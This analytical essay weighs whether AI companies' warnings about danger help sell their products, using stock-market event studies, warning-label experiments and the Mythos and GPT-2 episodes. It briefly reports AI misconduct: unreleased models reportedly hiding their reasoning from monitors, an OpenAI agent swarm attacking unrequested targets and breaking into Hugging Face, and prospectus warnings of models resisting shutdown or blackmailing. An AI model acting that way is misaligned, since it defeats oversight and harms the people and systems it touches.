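A warning that a product is dangerous makes it sound powerful only if listeners assume that a less capable product couldn't do so much harm. This is reasonable for cyberattacks, because breaking into a well-defended network takes skill. But many dangerous products are just badly made. In *Dear AI Companies*, the computer scientist Newport imagines Ford publishing a slick report to say that its F-150 pickup trucks might soon burst into flames, and that it can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist. He uses the example to argue that Anthropic's June 2026 report on self-improving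 AI was absurd, and he calls this kind of publicity "doom trolling". The example also counts against the idea that calling a product dangerous helps to sell it, because nobody would conclude from a truck's tendency to catch fire that it had a good engine.

People who already think AI is impressive may hear a warning as a boast, while others may hear it as notice that the product is defective. In *Selling You The End Of The World*, Bode argues that if software escapes human control and does damage, its makers have incompetently designed a bad product and should face prosecution. He also suggests replacing "AI" in headlines with "software automation" to see whether they still sound as dramatic.

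The argument that power makes a model valuable assumes that the buyer can direct that power. A bank would pay for a model that finds holes in the bank's own software. It would pay much less for one that might hide its reasoning from the people monitoring it, as employees told Mills some unreleased models do. A company also earns nothing directly from a model it judges too dangerous to release.

The last step assumes that buyers believe the warning and that it attracts them more than it makes them worry about accidents, lawsuits and new regulation. Customers have little reason to rely on a chief executive's description of AI, since they can try two chatbots on their own work and keep the better one. Investors can test less, because much of what they are paying for doesn't exist yet, so the argument is more plausible for them than for customers. It may also apply to recruits, whom Techdirt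 mentions alongside investors as people who might find a future superintelligence appealing.

Even then, a warning about AI in general makes a competitor's model sound just as powerful as the speaker's.

#### Selling caution

A company can also use warnings to look responsible. Marcus called the labs' talk of a slowdown "pre-IPO marketing" and added that he saw it as an effort to address the public backlash against AI. Bode thinks Anthropic wants the public to believe that its software is more capable than it is and that the company is developing it ethically.

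A reputation for caution can help sell a product even if buyers don't take danger as a sign of power. Hospital managers might choose the supplier that talks most about safety even if they think the talk of extinction is silly. This would also explain why a company would warn about the whole industry, since buyers value a careful supplier more when AI in general sounds more dangerous.

Anthropic's reputation for caution could suffer if that caution turned out to have required no sacrifice. Daily Sabah reported that Anthropic's June proposal for a temporary global halt would apply only if no competitor used the pause to get ahead, a condition few expect anyone to meet soon. In February, Anthropic had revised its internal guidelines to separate what it will refuse to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should avoid but won't give up unilaterally. Both policies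 make sense for a company that fears being overtaken by a less careful one, but they also let Anthropic recommend restraint without losing any sales.

### Critics who repeat the sales pitch

Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the best-known name for this argument, "criti-hype", in his 2021 essay *You're Doing It Wrong*. He defined it as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". A company claims that its product can do something astonishing, and a critic describes the terrible consequences without asking whether it can. This gives the critic an urgent subject and the company an endorsement of its claim from an apparent opponent. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* applied the idea to social media and genetics as well as AI.

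Vinsel's targets included Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology. In the film *The Social Dilemma*, Harris said that two billion people would have thoughts they didn't intend to have because of decisions by social media designers. Vinsel objected that Harris gave no evidence that designers can do this.

Vinsel was writing mainly about outside critics. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), extends the term "criti-hype" to people inside the companies, including Coxon and Hubinger. He accepts that they are sincere but argues that they confuse two meanings of the word "goal". When researchers say that a language model has a goal, they are describing a regular pattern in its output, and Seymour thinks the model has no more inner purpose than a thermostat. In the extinction story, however, the goal becomes a real cause of further goals, such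 as avoiding being switched off and gathering resources. He says criti-hype exploits this shift in meaning.

Seymour's thermostat comparison doesn't rule out danger, because a thermostat has no desires but a faulty one can still burn a house down. According to Internazionale's summary of his argument, *Il panico fa crescere i guadagni* (2026), Seymour explains the break-in at Hugging Face by noting that OpenAI had connected its models to tools and loosened their safety restrictions for a test, so the models were doing what OpenAI had set them up to do. This is a good reason not to call the incident a rebellion, but Hugging Face still suffered a break-in that nobody at OpenAI had intended.

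Calling a warning criti-hype can't show that it is false, because the term applies only if the claim the critic repeats is inflated, and someone has to examine the technology to establish that. Nor does every critic who accepts the danger help the industry. Ball is right that boosters and doomers both proclaim AI's power, but they can want different things done about it. Garrison Lovely's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), which Jacobin published eight days before Seymour's article, treats the existential risks as real and argues that managing them will require taking on the industry's concentrated power.

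Some of the industry's left-wing opponents dislike the word "hype". In *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, Blix and Glimmer worry that critics who dismiss doomerism as advertising, or AI as a scam, are poorly equipped to understand what is going on. Their examples include governments revoking visas because AI tools flagged what someone had said. People lose their visas this way even if the tools are unreliable.

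### How promises attract money

Sociologists have studied how talk about a technology's future affects its development for more than 20 years, in a field called the sociology of expectations. Its central finding, as described in an essay from the Society for Social Studies of Science (4S), is that collective excitement mobilises resources, draws in new people and creates pressure to move faster.

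An early promise commits nobody to much. But once a funder has spent money on it, the researchers have to show progress and the funder has to defend the decision. Other funders then join in because they are afraid of missing out. All of them have a reason to repeat the promise, and many will believe it.

According to Tech Policy Press' *Expanding Hype Literacy to Protect Democracy*, startup programmes such as Y Combinator, where Sam Altman was once president, train founders to exaggerate the size of their market and how finished their product is. Many investors also urge founders to do this.

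Fear can attract money in the same way. The AI Now Institute gives the example of the Reagan administration's Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent a billion dollars of public money on AI and computing in the 1980s and failed by its own standards. Hopes for new military capabilities drove the programme, but so did anxiety that Japan would dominate the field.

Seymour describes a similar pattern at today's companies with the phrase "The risk is the justification". The argument is that if AI is coming anyway and could kill everyone, conscientious people should build it before careless ones do, which will take a great deal of money. Altman has also backed a business that sells a remedy, his identity venture Worldcoin, which presents itself as infrastructure that will let everyone take part in the economy of the AI age.

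#### Deep hype

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) is the fullest attempt to apply these ideas to AGI. It defines "deep hype" as the promise that a technology will transform civilisation at some undefined time in the future. Nobody can check that promise now, so attention and investment can continue for decades, whereas ordinary hype usually surrounds a particular product or breakthrough and fades when the product disappoints.

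Belsunces Gonçalves lists nine uncertainties that sustain deep hype. Four are about what AGI means, what people would use it for, when it will arrive and how it would make money. The other five are about its consequences for government, the economy, rivalry between states, human survival and ethics. Each lets promoters adjust their claims. For example, they can say AGI is near when they want investment and regulatory freedom, and far off when someone asks for results. The extinction warnings are an example of "wishful worries", imagined threats that overshadow urgent present ones. They also make technology leaders look like ethical guardians of the future.

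This describes well how elastic the word "AGI" has been, but it explains less well why people invested. The paper is theoretical and relies on statements and documents from AGI's leading promoters. It notes that OpenAI raised $40 billion in April 2025 at a valuation of $300 billion, but it doesn't compare this with what a company with similar products and less dramatic rhetoric would have raised. ChatGPT was already hugely popular, which could explain much of the investors' interest. The paper also places the pause letter six days after Altman's May 2023 Senate testimony, but the letter came out almost two months before the testimony.

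Another difficulty is that the theory counts both utopian promises and extinction warnings as hype, so it is hard to think of anything an AI company could say about AGI that would count against the theory. The predicted future is also less undefined now that OpenAI and the AI Futures Project have dated their forecasts. If those dates pass and the forecasts have not come true, the companies may well redefine their terms, as Belsunces Gonçalves would predict, but everyone will be able to see the change.

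### Experiments on warnings and admissions

Laboratory evidence that warnings can attract people comes mostly from research on entertainment. In 1996 the psychologists Brad Bushman and Angela Stack published three experiments on warning labels for violent television. The experiments tested whether a label makes a programme less attractive, like tainted fruit, or more attractive, like forbidden fruit.

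Wren's *Forbidden Fruit vs. Tainted Fruit* summarises results showing that warning labels increased interest in violent programmes, especially when the warning came from the US Surgeon General. The labels raised interest most among people high in reactance, a tendency to resist being told what to do. Labels advising viewer discretion raised interest more than labels that only said the film contained violence.

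Gosselt, De Jong and Van Hoof (2012), in *Effects of Media Ratings on Children and Adolescents*, suspected that the 1996 study's materials had produced the effect. They report that 360 college students read one-paragraph descriptions of twelve invented films. The warnings were in capital letters between asterisks, so they stood out far more than they would on a real package.

Gosselt and colleagues instead showed 657 Dutch pupils, aged 9 to 11 or 13 to 15, the covers of ten real DVDs or video games. Some covers carried age ratings, or symbols for violence, sex and bad language, at their normal size. The pupils then scored each product's appeal out of ten:

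| What the cover showed | Average appeal |
|---|---|
| No age rating | 6.00 |
| A rating for which the pupil was old enough | 6.02 |
| A rating for which the pupil was too young | 6.01 |
| No warning symbols | 6.08 |
| Warning symbols | 5.94 |

The age ratings made no difference. The warning symbols made the products slightly less appealing, but across the whole group the effect fell just short of statistical significance. It was significant among the younger children, whose scores were 6.12 with the symbols and 6.45 without them. Even the pupils who scored high on both reactance and thrill-seeking were no keener on the products with warnings.

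Gosselt and colleagues think the forbidden-fruit effect may occur only when the warning is prominent and people have very little information about the product. If so, the effect should be weak among AI's customers, who can use the product before paying for it. Investors in an unfinished technology are more like the 1996 students, who had only one paragraph and a warning in capitals to judge by.

Age is another reason for caution. A 2003 review by Bushman and Joanne Cantor, which Gosselt and colleagues describe, found that the attraction grew until about the age of 22 and then declined. Most people who manage pension funds or buy software for banks are older than that. The average effect in the review was 0.25 for males and 0.003 for females, where zero means no effect.

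Anyone who hears Amodei talk about extinction can also still use Claude, so the warning takes away no freedom that they might resent losing. Withholding a model is closer to forbidden fruit, because people can't use it. In a 1992 experiment by Simmons, 65 college students saw a list of nine rock albums, and some read that one was the only album declared legally obscene in Great Britain. Those students ranked that album significantly higher than the other students did.

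Olson cites a different body of research, from the 1940s onward, that found speakers can be more persuasive when they admit the weaknesses of their arguments. In the best-known early study, Carl Hovland and his colleagues played American soldiers radio talks arguing that the war against Japan would be long. One version also mentioned the reasons to expect a short war. That version worked better on soldiers who had initially disagreed and on the better educated, while the one-sided version worked better on those who already agreed.

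This may help explain why people respond well to Altman's candour. Olson notes that Altman openly discussed the privacy risks of his first start-up's main product while in his twenties. But the admission in such studies is usually small compared with the case it supports. A car salesman may win trust by conceding that the boot is a bit small, but conceding that a product might kill a great many people is a far larger admission and would probably not win trust.

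Nobody seems to have published a survey or experiment that measures whether warnings about AI raise demand for it. The AI Now Institute says that talk of existential risk ends up "fueling adoption", but it offers no adoption figures. Researchers could easily test this directly by showing investors or purchasing managers the same product description with no warning, a warning about jobs, or a warning about loss of control, and asking what they would pay. Until someone does this, the advertising argument rests on analogy and particular cases.

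### Why other industries kept quiet

A reader commenting on Newport's post argued that if danger sold products, more companies would probably advertise it. The reader wrote that fossil fuel companies knew in the 1970s that their products posed grave risks and went to great lengths to conceal this. Another reader replied that either concealing a danger or advertising one can help a company's share price.

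They could both be right, because only some dangers are evidence that a product is useful. A model that can break into computers is good at something a security firm needs, but the fact that oil warms the climate has no bearing on how well it runs a car. Other industries keep quiet about the dangers of their products, which shows that danger in general doesn't sell, though a danger that demonstrates a useful ability might.

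Newport thinks the companies are in the wrong whether or not their warnings help sales. He argues that if they believe their products may cause widespread harm, they should stop at once and try to stop everyone else, and if they don't, they are enriching a few shareholders by frightening millions of people. He leaves out the companies' stated position, that the danger is real but stopping alone would hand the lead to someone worse. People can sincerely believe this, even if it is self-serving or mistaken.

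### Three dangers that outsiders could check

#### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced that it would not release the full version of GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text, because people might use it to produce deceptive or abusive material in bulk. It released increasingly large versions over the following months and the full model that November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. Olson concludes that nothing happened, except that people became more intrigued by what OpenAI was building.

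GPT-2 is the critics' strongest example. The model was far weaker than the publicity suggested, and the publicity continued after the danger had passed. However, OpenAI had no commercial product to sell in 2019, so any gain had to come through investors, recruits or reputation. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI that July, but nobody has shown that the warning influenced its decision. OpenAI also could not have known in February how people would use the model, and releasing it in stages was an easy way to find out.

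#### Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic said that its forthcoming model Mythos was too dangerous for general release because it could find flaws in a wide range of software, including operating systems and browsers. Some were zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws the software's makers don't yet know about. Only a few vetted companies, including Apple and Amazon, would get access. Anthropic would first work with technology firms to secure their software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Olson found the evidence unsettling, but wrote that outsiders could hardly judge how far the warnings were scaremongering without seeing the model.

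Outsiders have since been able to check some of the results. The security firm VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI and counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Maintainers usually fix only real flaws, so the AI's ability to find them is real. Only about 4% were marked as fixed, which could mean that maintainers were overwhelmed or that many of the flaws were minor.

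Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that the total for all software had passed 100,000 by mid-November, a surge that VulnCheck attributes mostly to AI. The share that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%, so the number of exploited flaws roughly doubled too. That increase falls well short of havoc, but it doesn't show what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos to everyone in April.

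The episode brought Anthropic worldwide attention for a model that hardly anyone could use, and partnerships with some of the world's largest companies while it was preparing to sell shares. By November, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), it was selling the same underlying model in two forms: Fable, with strong safeguards, for general use, and Mythos, for approved organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research. In this case danger did imply power, and power did imply value, because security teams pay for the same ability to find flaws that attackers want.

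The warning also had costs for Anthropic, which gave up months of wider sales. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* claims that the warning scared the corporations that license Anthropic's products. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how many of them bought less, or more, as a result.

#### The cryptography findings

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of codes meant to resist quantum computers. An internal Claude model had found the results. One paper describes a new attack, and the other three support the security of some lattice systems. Publishing those three would make little sense if the company only wanted to frighten people. A computer program checked the proofs, according to The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026).

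The attack could let a quantum computer solve certain lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, which means that the work grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but far more slowly than exponentially. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the method does not break the two main US standards. The panel expects the attack to improve but advises organisations to keep moving to codes that resist quantum computers. On 3 December NIST, the US agency that sets the standards, said it remained confident in them.

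The model had done impressive mathematics, and the immediate danger was small. The papers are good publicity for Claude as a researcher, but they appeared eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, too late to raise the price of the offering.

Other discoveries, about cryptography now in use, remain unpublished. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that US officials responded by urging a faster switch to newer codes, but said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December that they had restricted access to their findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

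The public can't check these discoveries as it could check the lattice papers. The reaction of officials, who have no shares to sell, is some evidence that the discoveries are serious. The companies get a reputation for both power and discretion without having to show anyone the work. But they have also attracted the attention of the National Security Agency, which reportedly asked both to pause their cryptography research.

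## What investors did when companies warned

Share prices publicly record how investors react to a warning, while customers rarely tell anyone how it affected them. Over a weekend in September 2026, the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown, so investors had their first full chance to respond the following Monday. Two months later, Anthropic went public with a prospectus that mentioned existential risks to humanity.

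A call to slow AI down should move share prices differently from a warning that AI is dangerous. News of danger could raise or lower the profits investors expect a company to make, and so its share price, depending on whether they think first of AI's power or of lawsuits. A call for a slowdown mostly concerns spending. If developers build new models more slowly, they may buy fewer chips, so an investor might sell a chipmaker's shares without believing AI is dangerous. Shares in companies that fear competition from AI should rise. The effect on developers is hard to predict, because an agreed slowdown would delay their new products but also save them money and protect whoever was ahead.

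### Amodei's call for a slowdown

On Saturday 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei called on the industry to improve its models more slowly (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. His second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, in the incident that led to the break-in at Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

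He proposed three steps. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of continuous access its employees have, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Some bank supervisors already work inside banks this way. Anthropic immediately committed to this step. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. This would need government help because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, although verifying that everyone complied would be difficult.

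Amodei wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from studying them. He now thought that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. But he also wrote that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and that developers could coordinate without giving up their commercial advantage, so investors who read that far would have had little reason to panic.

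Before markets opened, Burgess, Hsu and Yokoyama (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI warning may weigh on chip stocks, but trade seen intact* that Altman had backed the proposal and Musk had written "Dario is right". In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto writes that Hassabis also expressed support and that Altman promised to let independent evaluators into OpenAI. Alberto also mentions the cynical reading that the essay was "a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO" (initial public offering, a company's first sale of shares to the public).

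### What happened on Monday 14 September

Shares in companies that supply the AI industry fell sharply, while most of the market did not. Nvidia closed down 3.4% in New York, and SoftBank, a major investor in OpenAI, lost 10.7% in Tokyo (Choe, 2026, *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier*). Nvidia's rivals AMD and Intel also fell (Los Angeles Times, *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel*), as did the memory-chip maker Micron (CBS News, 2026, *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown*). RTTNews' *U.S. Stocks Pare Early Losses But Still Close Mostly Lower* (2026) lists the chip and software indices, and Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026) lists the S&P 500, an index of large American companies.

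| Share or index | Change on 14 September |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | −3.4% |
| AMD | −4% |
| Intel | −6% |
| Micron | −5.3% |
| Philadelphia Semiconductor Index | −5.9% |
| SoftBank | −10.7% |
| S&P 500 | −0.48% |
| Dow Jones U.S. Software Index | +3.3% |

#### An event study for Nvidia

Part of any share's movement on a given day has nothing to do with the company, because the whole market is moving. Economists remove that part with a method called an event study. They calculate an abnormal return, which is the share's actual return minus the return they would have expected given what the market did:

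abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Alpha (α) is the share's average daily drift when the market doesn't move. Beta (β) is how far the share usually moves when the market moves by 1%. Researchers normally estimate both from several months of daily prices before the event. For Nvidia, we can roughly treat alpha as zero, because even a share that gains 50% a year drifts by less than 0.2% a day. We also suppose that beta is 1.5.

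The S&P 500 fell by 0.48%, so with an assumed beta of 1.5, Nvidia's expected return was 1.5 × −0.48%, or −0.72%. Nvidia returned −3.4%, which leaves an abnormal return of −2.68%. A beta of 1 would give −2.92% and a beta of 2 would give −2.44%, so the assumption hardly matters on a day when the market moved so little. Nvidia's price fell by about $7.40 to $210.96, and the market's general movement accounts for only about $1.60 of that. The market's share may be slightly smaller, because Nvidia is large enough to have contributed to the index's fall.

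Whether −2.7% is unusual depends on how much Nvidia's shares normally move for company-specific reasons. By the usual statistical standard, an abnormal return should be about twice its daily standard deviation to count as more than noise. Nvidia's standard deviation would therefore have to be below about 1.4%, and it may be higher than that. Its shares fell 4.2% on Friday 30 October amid worries about AI spending, according to the Los Angeles Times' *More drops for AI and tech stocks overshadow gains* (2026). Micron's shares moved even more during a week in June when no chief executive had called for a slowdown. They fell 13.3% one day, rose 9.9% the next and fell 1.4% the day after that, according to the Los Angeles Times' *More swings for AI stocks drag Wall Street back* (2026).

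The fall in the chip index is harder to attribute to chance, because an index averages out events specific to individual companies. With the same assumed beta, its abnormal return was about −5.2%. Chip stocks have fallen further on other AI news. In January 2025, a cheap model from the Chinese company DeepSeek made investors doubt that developers would need so many expensive chips, and the index lost 9.2% and Nvidia about 17% in one day, according to Global News' *After DeepSeek shock, U.S. tech stocks recover some losses* (2025).

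#### Other reasons for the fall

An event study can't separate the effect of Amodei's essay from that of other news that affected AI companies on the same day. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, was about to announce its decision on interest rates, and Xinhua reported that traders saw an 88% chance of a rise. Higher rates make data centres more expensive to finance and make distant profits worth less today. Oil prices had also jumped after an attack on a Saudi pipeline, and RTTNews thought the market as a whole was mostly following oil prices.

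Burgess and colleagues note that an index of American chip shares had also already dropped 14% since June, as investors questioned whether AI would ever earn back what companies were spending on it. Investors who already suspected they had paid too much would have needed little further reason to sell.

SoftBank's fall has its own explanation. In an interview that Fortune published the same Saturday, Altman said this was an "ill-advised moment" for OpenAI to go public and that it would not do so in 2026, so SoftBank would have to wait longer to turn its OpenAI shares into cash. Altman cited safety as a reason for the delay, which partly related the news to the call to slow down, but investors could dislike the delay without having any opinion about runaway AI.

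Interest rates are the least convincing of these explanations for that day. Traders had been betting on a rise before the weekend, so prices should already have reflected most of it. By Choe's figures, the yield on ten-year US government bonds touched 5% in the morning but finished at 4.98%, up from 4.96% on Friday.

Rates and oil also can't easily explain why software shares rose. Investors had earlier sold shares in companies such as Adobe, Autodesk and Intuit because they expected AI to undercut them. On 14 September Adobe rose 5.3%, Intuit 5.5% and Autodesk 7.8%. If investors had just been selling expensive technology shares, software shares should have fallen too. The split between chip and software shares is what one would expect if investors thought AI might now advance more slowly. It is the best evidence that the call for a slowdown moved prices.

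The fall in AI stocks is poor evidence of how investors react to danger, because they may have been reacting to the prospect of a slowdown. Analysts quoted in The Straits Times' *Global AI stocks tumble as industry’s biggest names sound the alarm* worried about who would pay for data centres if the race slowed, since the debts and power contracts would remain. A better test would be how stocks moved just after Coxon's posts, when investors had heard a frightening warning but the heads of the companies had not yet asked for a slowdown.

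### The recovery

The fall didn't last. On 17 September, the day after the Federal Reserve raised interest rates by a quarter of a percentage point, Intel rose by as much as 10%, AMD by 7% and Nvidia by 3%, according to Mint's *Chip stocks surge*. The Nasdaq, an index heavy in technology shares, gained 0.7% over the week despite the bad start, according to The Brussels Times' *Nasdaq surges to a new record as AI stocks drive Wall Street* (2026). The index closed at a record high on 21 September, according to The Straits Times' *Nasdaq notches record-high close, AI optimism reignites and US Treasury yields retreat* (2026).

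Judging by prices in NDTV Profit's *Chips Signal Wall Street Recovery?*, Nvidia closed at about $229 on 28 September, roughly 5% above its price before the essay. AMD and Intel were then about 23% and 20% above their closing prices on 14 September. Other news helped, such as Nvidia's board authorising another $150 billion in share buybacks.

Investors may have misread the essay. KC Rajkumar, an analyst quoted in *KI-Aktien wie Micron, NVIDIA, AMD und Co. erholen sich*, correctly noted that Amodei never asks for slower construction of hardware. Rajkumar checked the supply chain and found no cancelled orders or delayed deliveries. He blamed the fall on bond yields and geopolitics, which doesn't fit well with how software shares moved. Before the market opened, Billy Leung, an investment strategist, had told Burgess and colleagues that a slower pace could even help by giving companies more time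 to make money from what they had already built.

Or investors may have understood the proposal and decided it wouldn't happen. President Trump had rejected a slowdown by Monday evening. A call for a slowdown should move prices by roughly the slowdown's effect on profits multiplied by the chance that anyone acts on the call, and that chance was shrinking. So the recovery doesn't show that investors thought an actual slowdown would be harmless.

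Anthropic's later promise would hardly affect chipmakers. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes a follow-up essay in which Amodei commits the company to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei would like an industry-wide rule of 60 to 90 days, but will not adopt one alone. Häggström, who wants development to stop, calculates that the 14-day waits would give humanity an extra 84 days over six generations of models.

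AI shares fell much further later that autumn. Chip companies lost about $3.7 trillion in market value in the four weeks after 6 October, and Intel's shares fell by nearly half, according to Hindustan Times' *Chip stocks rebound as Nvidia, AMD and Intel gain*. The newspaper attributed the losses to worries about AI spending and about the debts of companies that rent out computing power.

### What bond yields can show about AGI

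Share prices reveal what investors expect particular companies to earn. Interest rates may reveal something about whether they expect AGI at all. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish make this argument in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect to be dead. If people save less, borrowers have to offer more to attract their money, so both a wonderful AGI and a lethal one should push up interest rates. A standard formula in economics expresses this, in simplified form:

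r ≈ δ + θg + p

In the equation r = δ + θg + p, r is the interest rate after inflation, δ is how impatient people are, g is the growth they expect in their consumption, θ is how quickly extra money loses its appeal as they get richer, and p is the yearly chance of extinction. If δ is 1%, θ is 1, g is 2% and p is 0, the rate is 3%. A 1% yearly chance of extinction would raise it to 4%. If people instead expected their consumption to grow by 10% a year, with no chance of extinction, the rate would be 11%.

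Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi applied this reasoning to AI news in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025). They measured how US bond yields moved around major model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. By the formula, investors had lowered either their growth forecasts or the probability they gave to extreme outcomes, whether extinction or extraordinary abundance. A new model doesn't necessarily bring investors closer to believing in AGI, since it can disappoint those who expected more. A release also reveals facts about a product, which a warning need not do. The study can't show whether warnings make investors more willing to fund the company that gives them.

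The formula allows a crude check on 14 September. If investors had taken Amodei's essay to mean that extinction was half a percentage point more likely in each of the next ten years, ten-year yields should have jumped by about half a point. They ended the day almost unchanged from Friday. Inflation, war and government debt also affect yields, so a small change in investors' fears could easily have gone unnoticed, but there is no sign of a large one. The war with Iran and rising government debt are enough to explain the rise in the ten-year yield from 3.97% in February to almost 5%, so that rise is not good evidence that investors expect AGI.

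### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic's prospectus, published on 2 November, warns that advanced AI systems without enough safeguards and oversight could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misuse them or give them a high degree of autonomy. Risk factors fill 93 of its 335 pages, or 28%, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. SpaceX, which also owns an AI business, used 38 of more than 250 pages for its risk factors. An earlier draft of Anthropic's prospectus, leaked to journalists, devoted 80 of its 261 pages to risks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing*.

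Many of the 93 pages of risks in Anthropic's IPO filing cover ordinary business problems. The company might lose key staff, run short of computing power, face local opposition to data centres or lose one of the few customers that provide much of its revenue. Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies share offerings, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). But few companies have to warn that their product might "resist shutdown" or resort to "blackmail", or that the entire insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover the damage.

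Companies write these risk factors largely so that investors who lose money can't claim they weren't warned. Section 11 of the US Securities Act of 1933 lets people who bought shares in an offering sue if the registration document misstated an important fact, or left out one that investors needed to avoid being misled. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. They can claim the difference between what they paid, up to the offer price, and what the shares are worth when they sue. Courts are also less willing to punish a company for an optimistic forecast if specific warnings accompanied it.

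Anthropic had more reason than most companies to disclose this risk in its prospectus. Amodei had spent years warning the public that AI could go catastrophically wrong. If the prospectus had omitted the risk and an accident had then sunk the shares, investors' lawyers would have used his essays as evidence against the company. Anthropic would have included the warning whether it expected existential risk to attract investors, repel them or make no difference. The warning is therefore very weak evidence of either salesmanship or sincerity.

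The founders' letter at the front of the prospectus is more revealing, because no law requires one. The founders describe building AI as harnessing cognition itself, and add that "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good". They present the company as set up largely to help the world enjoy AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. In this sales document, AI's danger and power appear together, along with the reputation for caution that Anthropic offers its business customers.

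### The share sale and the question of capital

Anthropic raised about $81 billion by selling 980 million shares at $83 each, the most raised in any initial public offering, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The shares rose 17% on 19 November, their first day of trading, which valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion. They fell 9% the next day and gained 5% the following Monday, according to Hindustan Times' *AI stocks rebound as AMD, Broadcom, Micron, TSMC recover*. They dropped below the offer price within a week of the debut, Terrats wrote in Fortune's *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (2026). By 4 December they were about 45% above it, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026).

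Anthropic raised a record sum despite years of warnings, a call for a slowdown and 93 pages of risks, so such talk does not frighten investors away altogether. But the fundraising doesn't show that the warnings attracted investors. Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in 2025 to nearly $4.6 billion, then passed $11.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026 alone. An accounting software company growing that fast would also have attracted plenty of investors. Reports of the second-quarter figures appeared on Sunday 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay, so even week-by-week data on investors' interest in Anthropic would make it hard to separate the effect of the essay from that of the revenue reports.

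The offering price doesn't settle the matter either, because it doesn't show what investors would have paid for the same company under a leader who never mentioned extinction. At $83 a share, the company was worth about $1.5 trillion. Believers in the advertising argument can point out that this was over 50% more than the $965 billion valuation in its previous private funding round. But it was also well short of the $2 trillion that the Los Angeles Times had reported the company was seeking, which gives sceptics a reason to doubt the argument.

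OpenAI's decision to postpone its share sale does not fit well with Marcus's description of the labs' talk as "pre-IPO marketing". Altman supported the call for a slowdown as publicly as anyone, but he put off the sale the marketing was supposed to help. He may also have had commercial reasons for the delay, since nervous investors pay less for shares. But if he thought warnings made investors keener, he had a reason to go ahead in September.

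The price falls of 14 September are only indirect evidence on this question, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was then a listed company. Investors marked down shares in the developers' chip suppliers and in one of OpenAI's largest shareholders. A developer could conceivably find it easier to raise money even on a day when its suppliers' shares fall.

Anthropic now has a share price, so researchers will be able to run event studies each time Amodei publishes a warning. They first need several months of ordinary trading data to estimate the stock's alpha and beta, and by 4 December they had only eleven days of data.

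## Whether warnings win rules that favour large companies

A company can also profit from a warning that frightens legislators into requiring expensive tests and licences, because competitors that can't afford them may drop out. Sacks accuses Anthropic of aiming for this. The question depends on what the rules say, who asked for them and who would pay, so share prices can't settle it.

### What counts as capture

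The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of regulatory capture in 1971. He argued that industries often seek regulation because a government can do things for them that they can't do alone, such as keep new competitors out. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) cites the well-known example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated US airlines and in 40 years never let a new company join the major carriers.

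Later definitions of regulatory capture are broader. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes Ernesto Dal Bó's definition, which covers any process through which "special interests affect state intervention" and would include ordinary lobbying. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, instead counts a policy as capture only if it harms the public interest and industry influence caused it.

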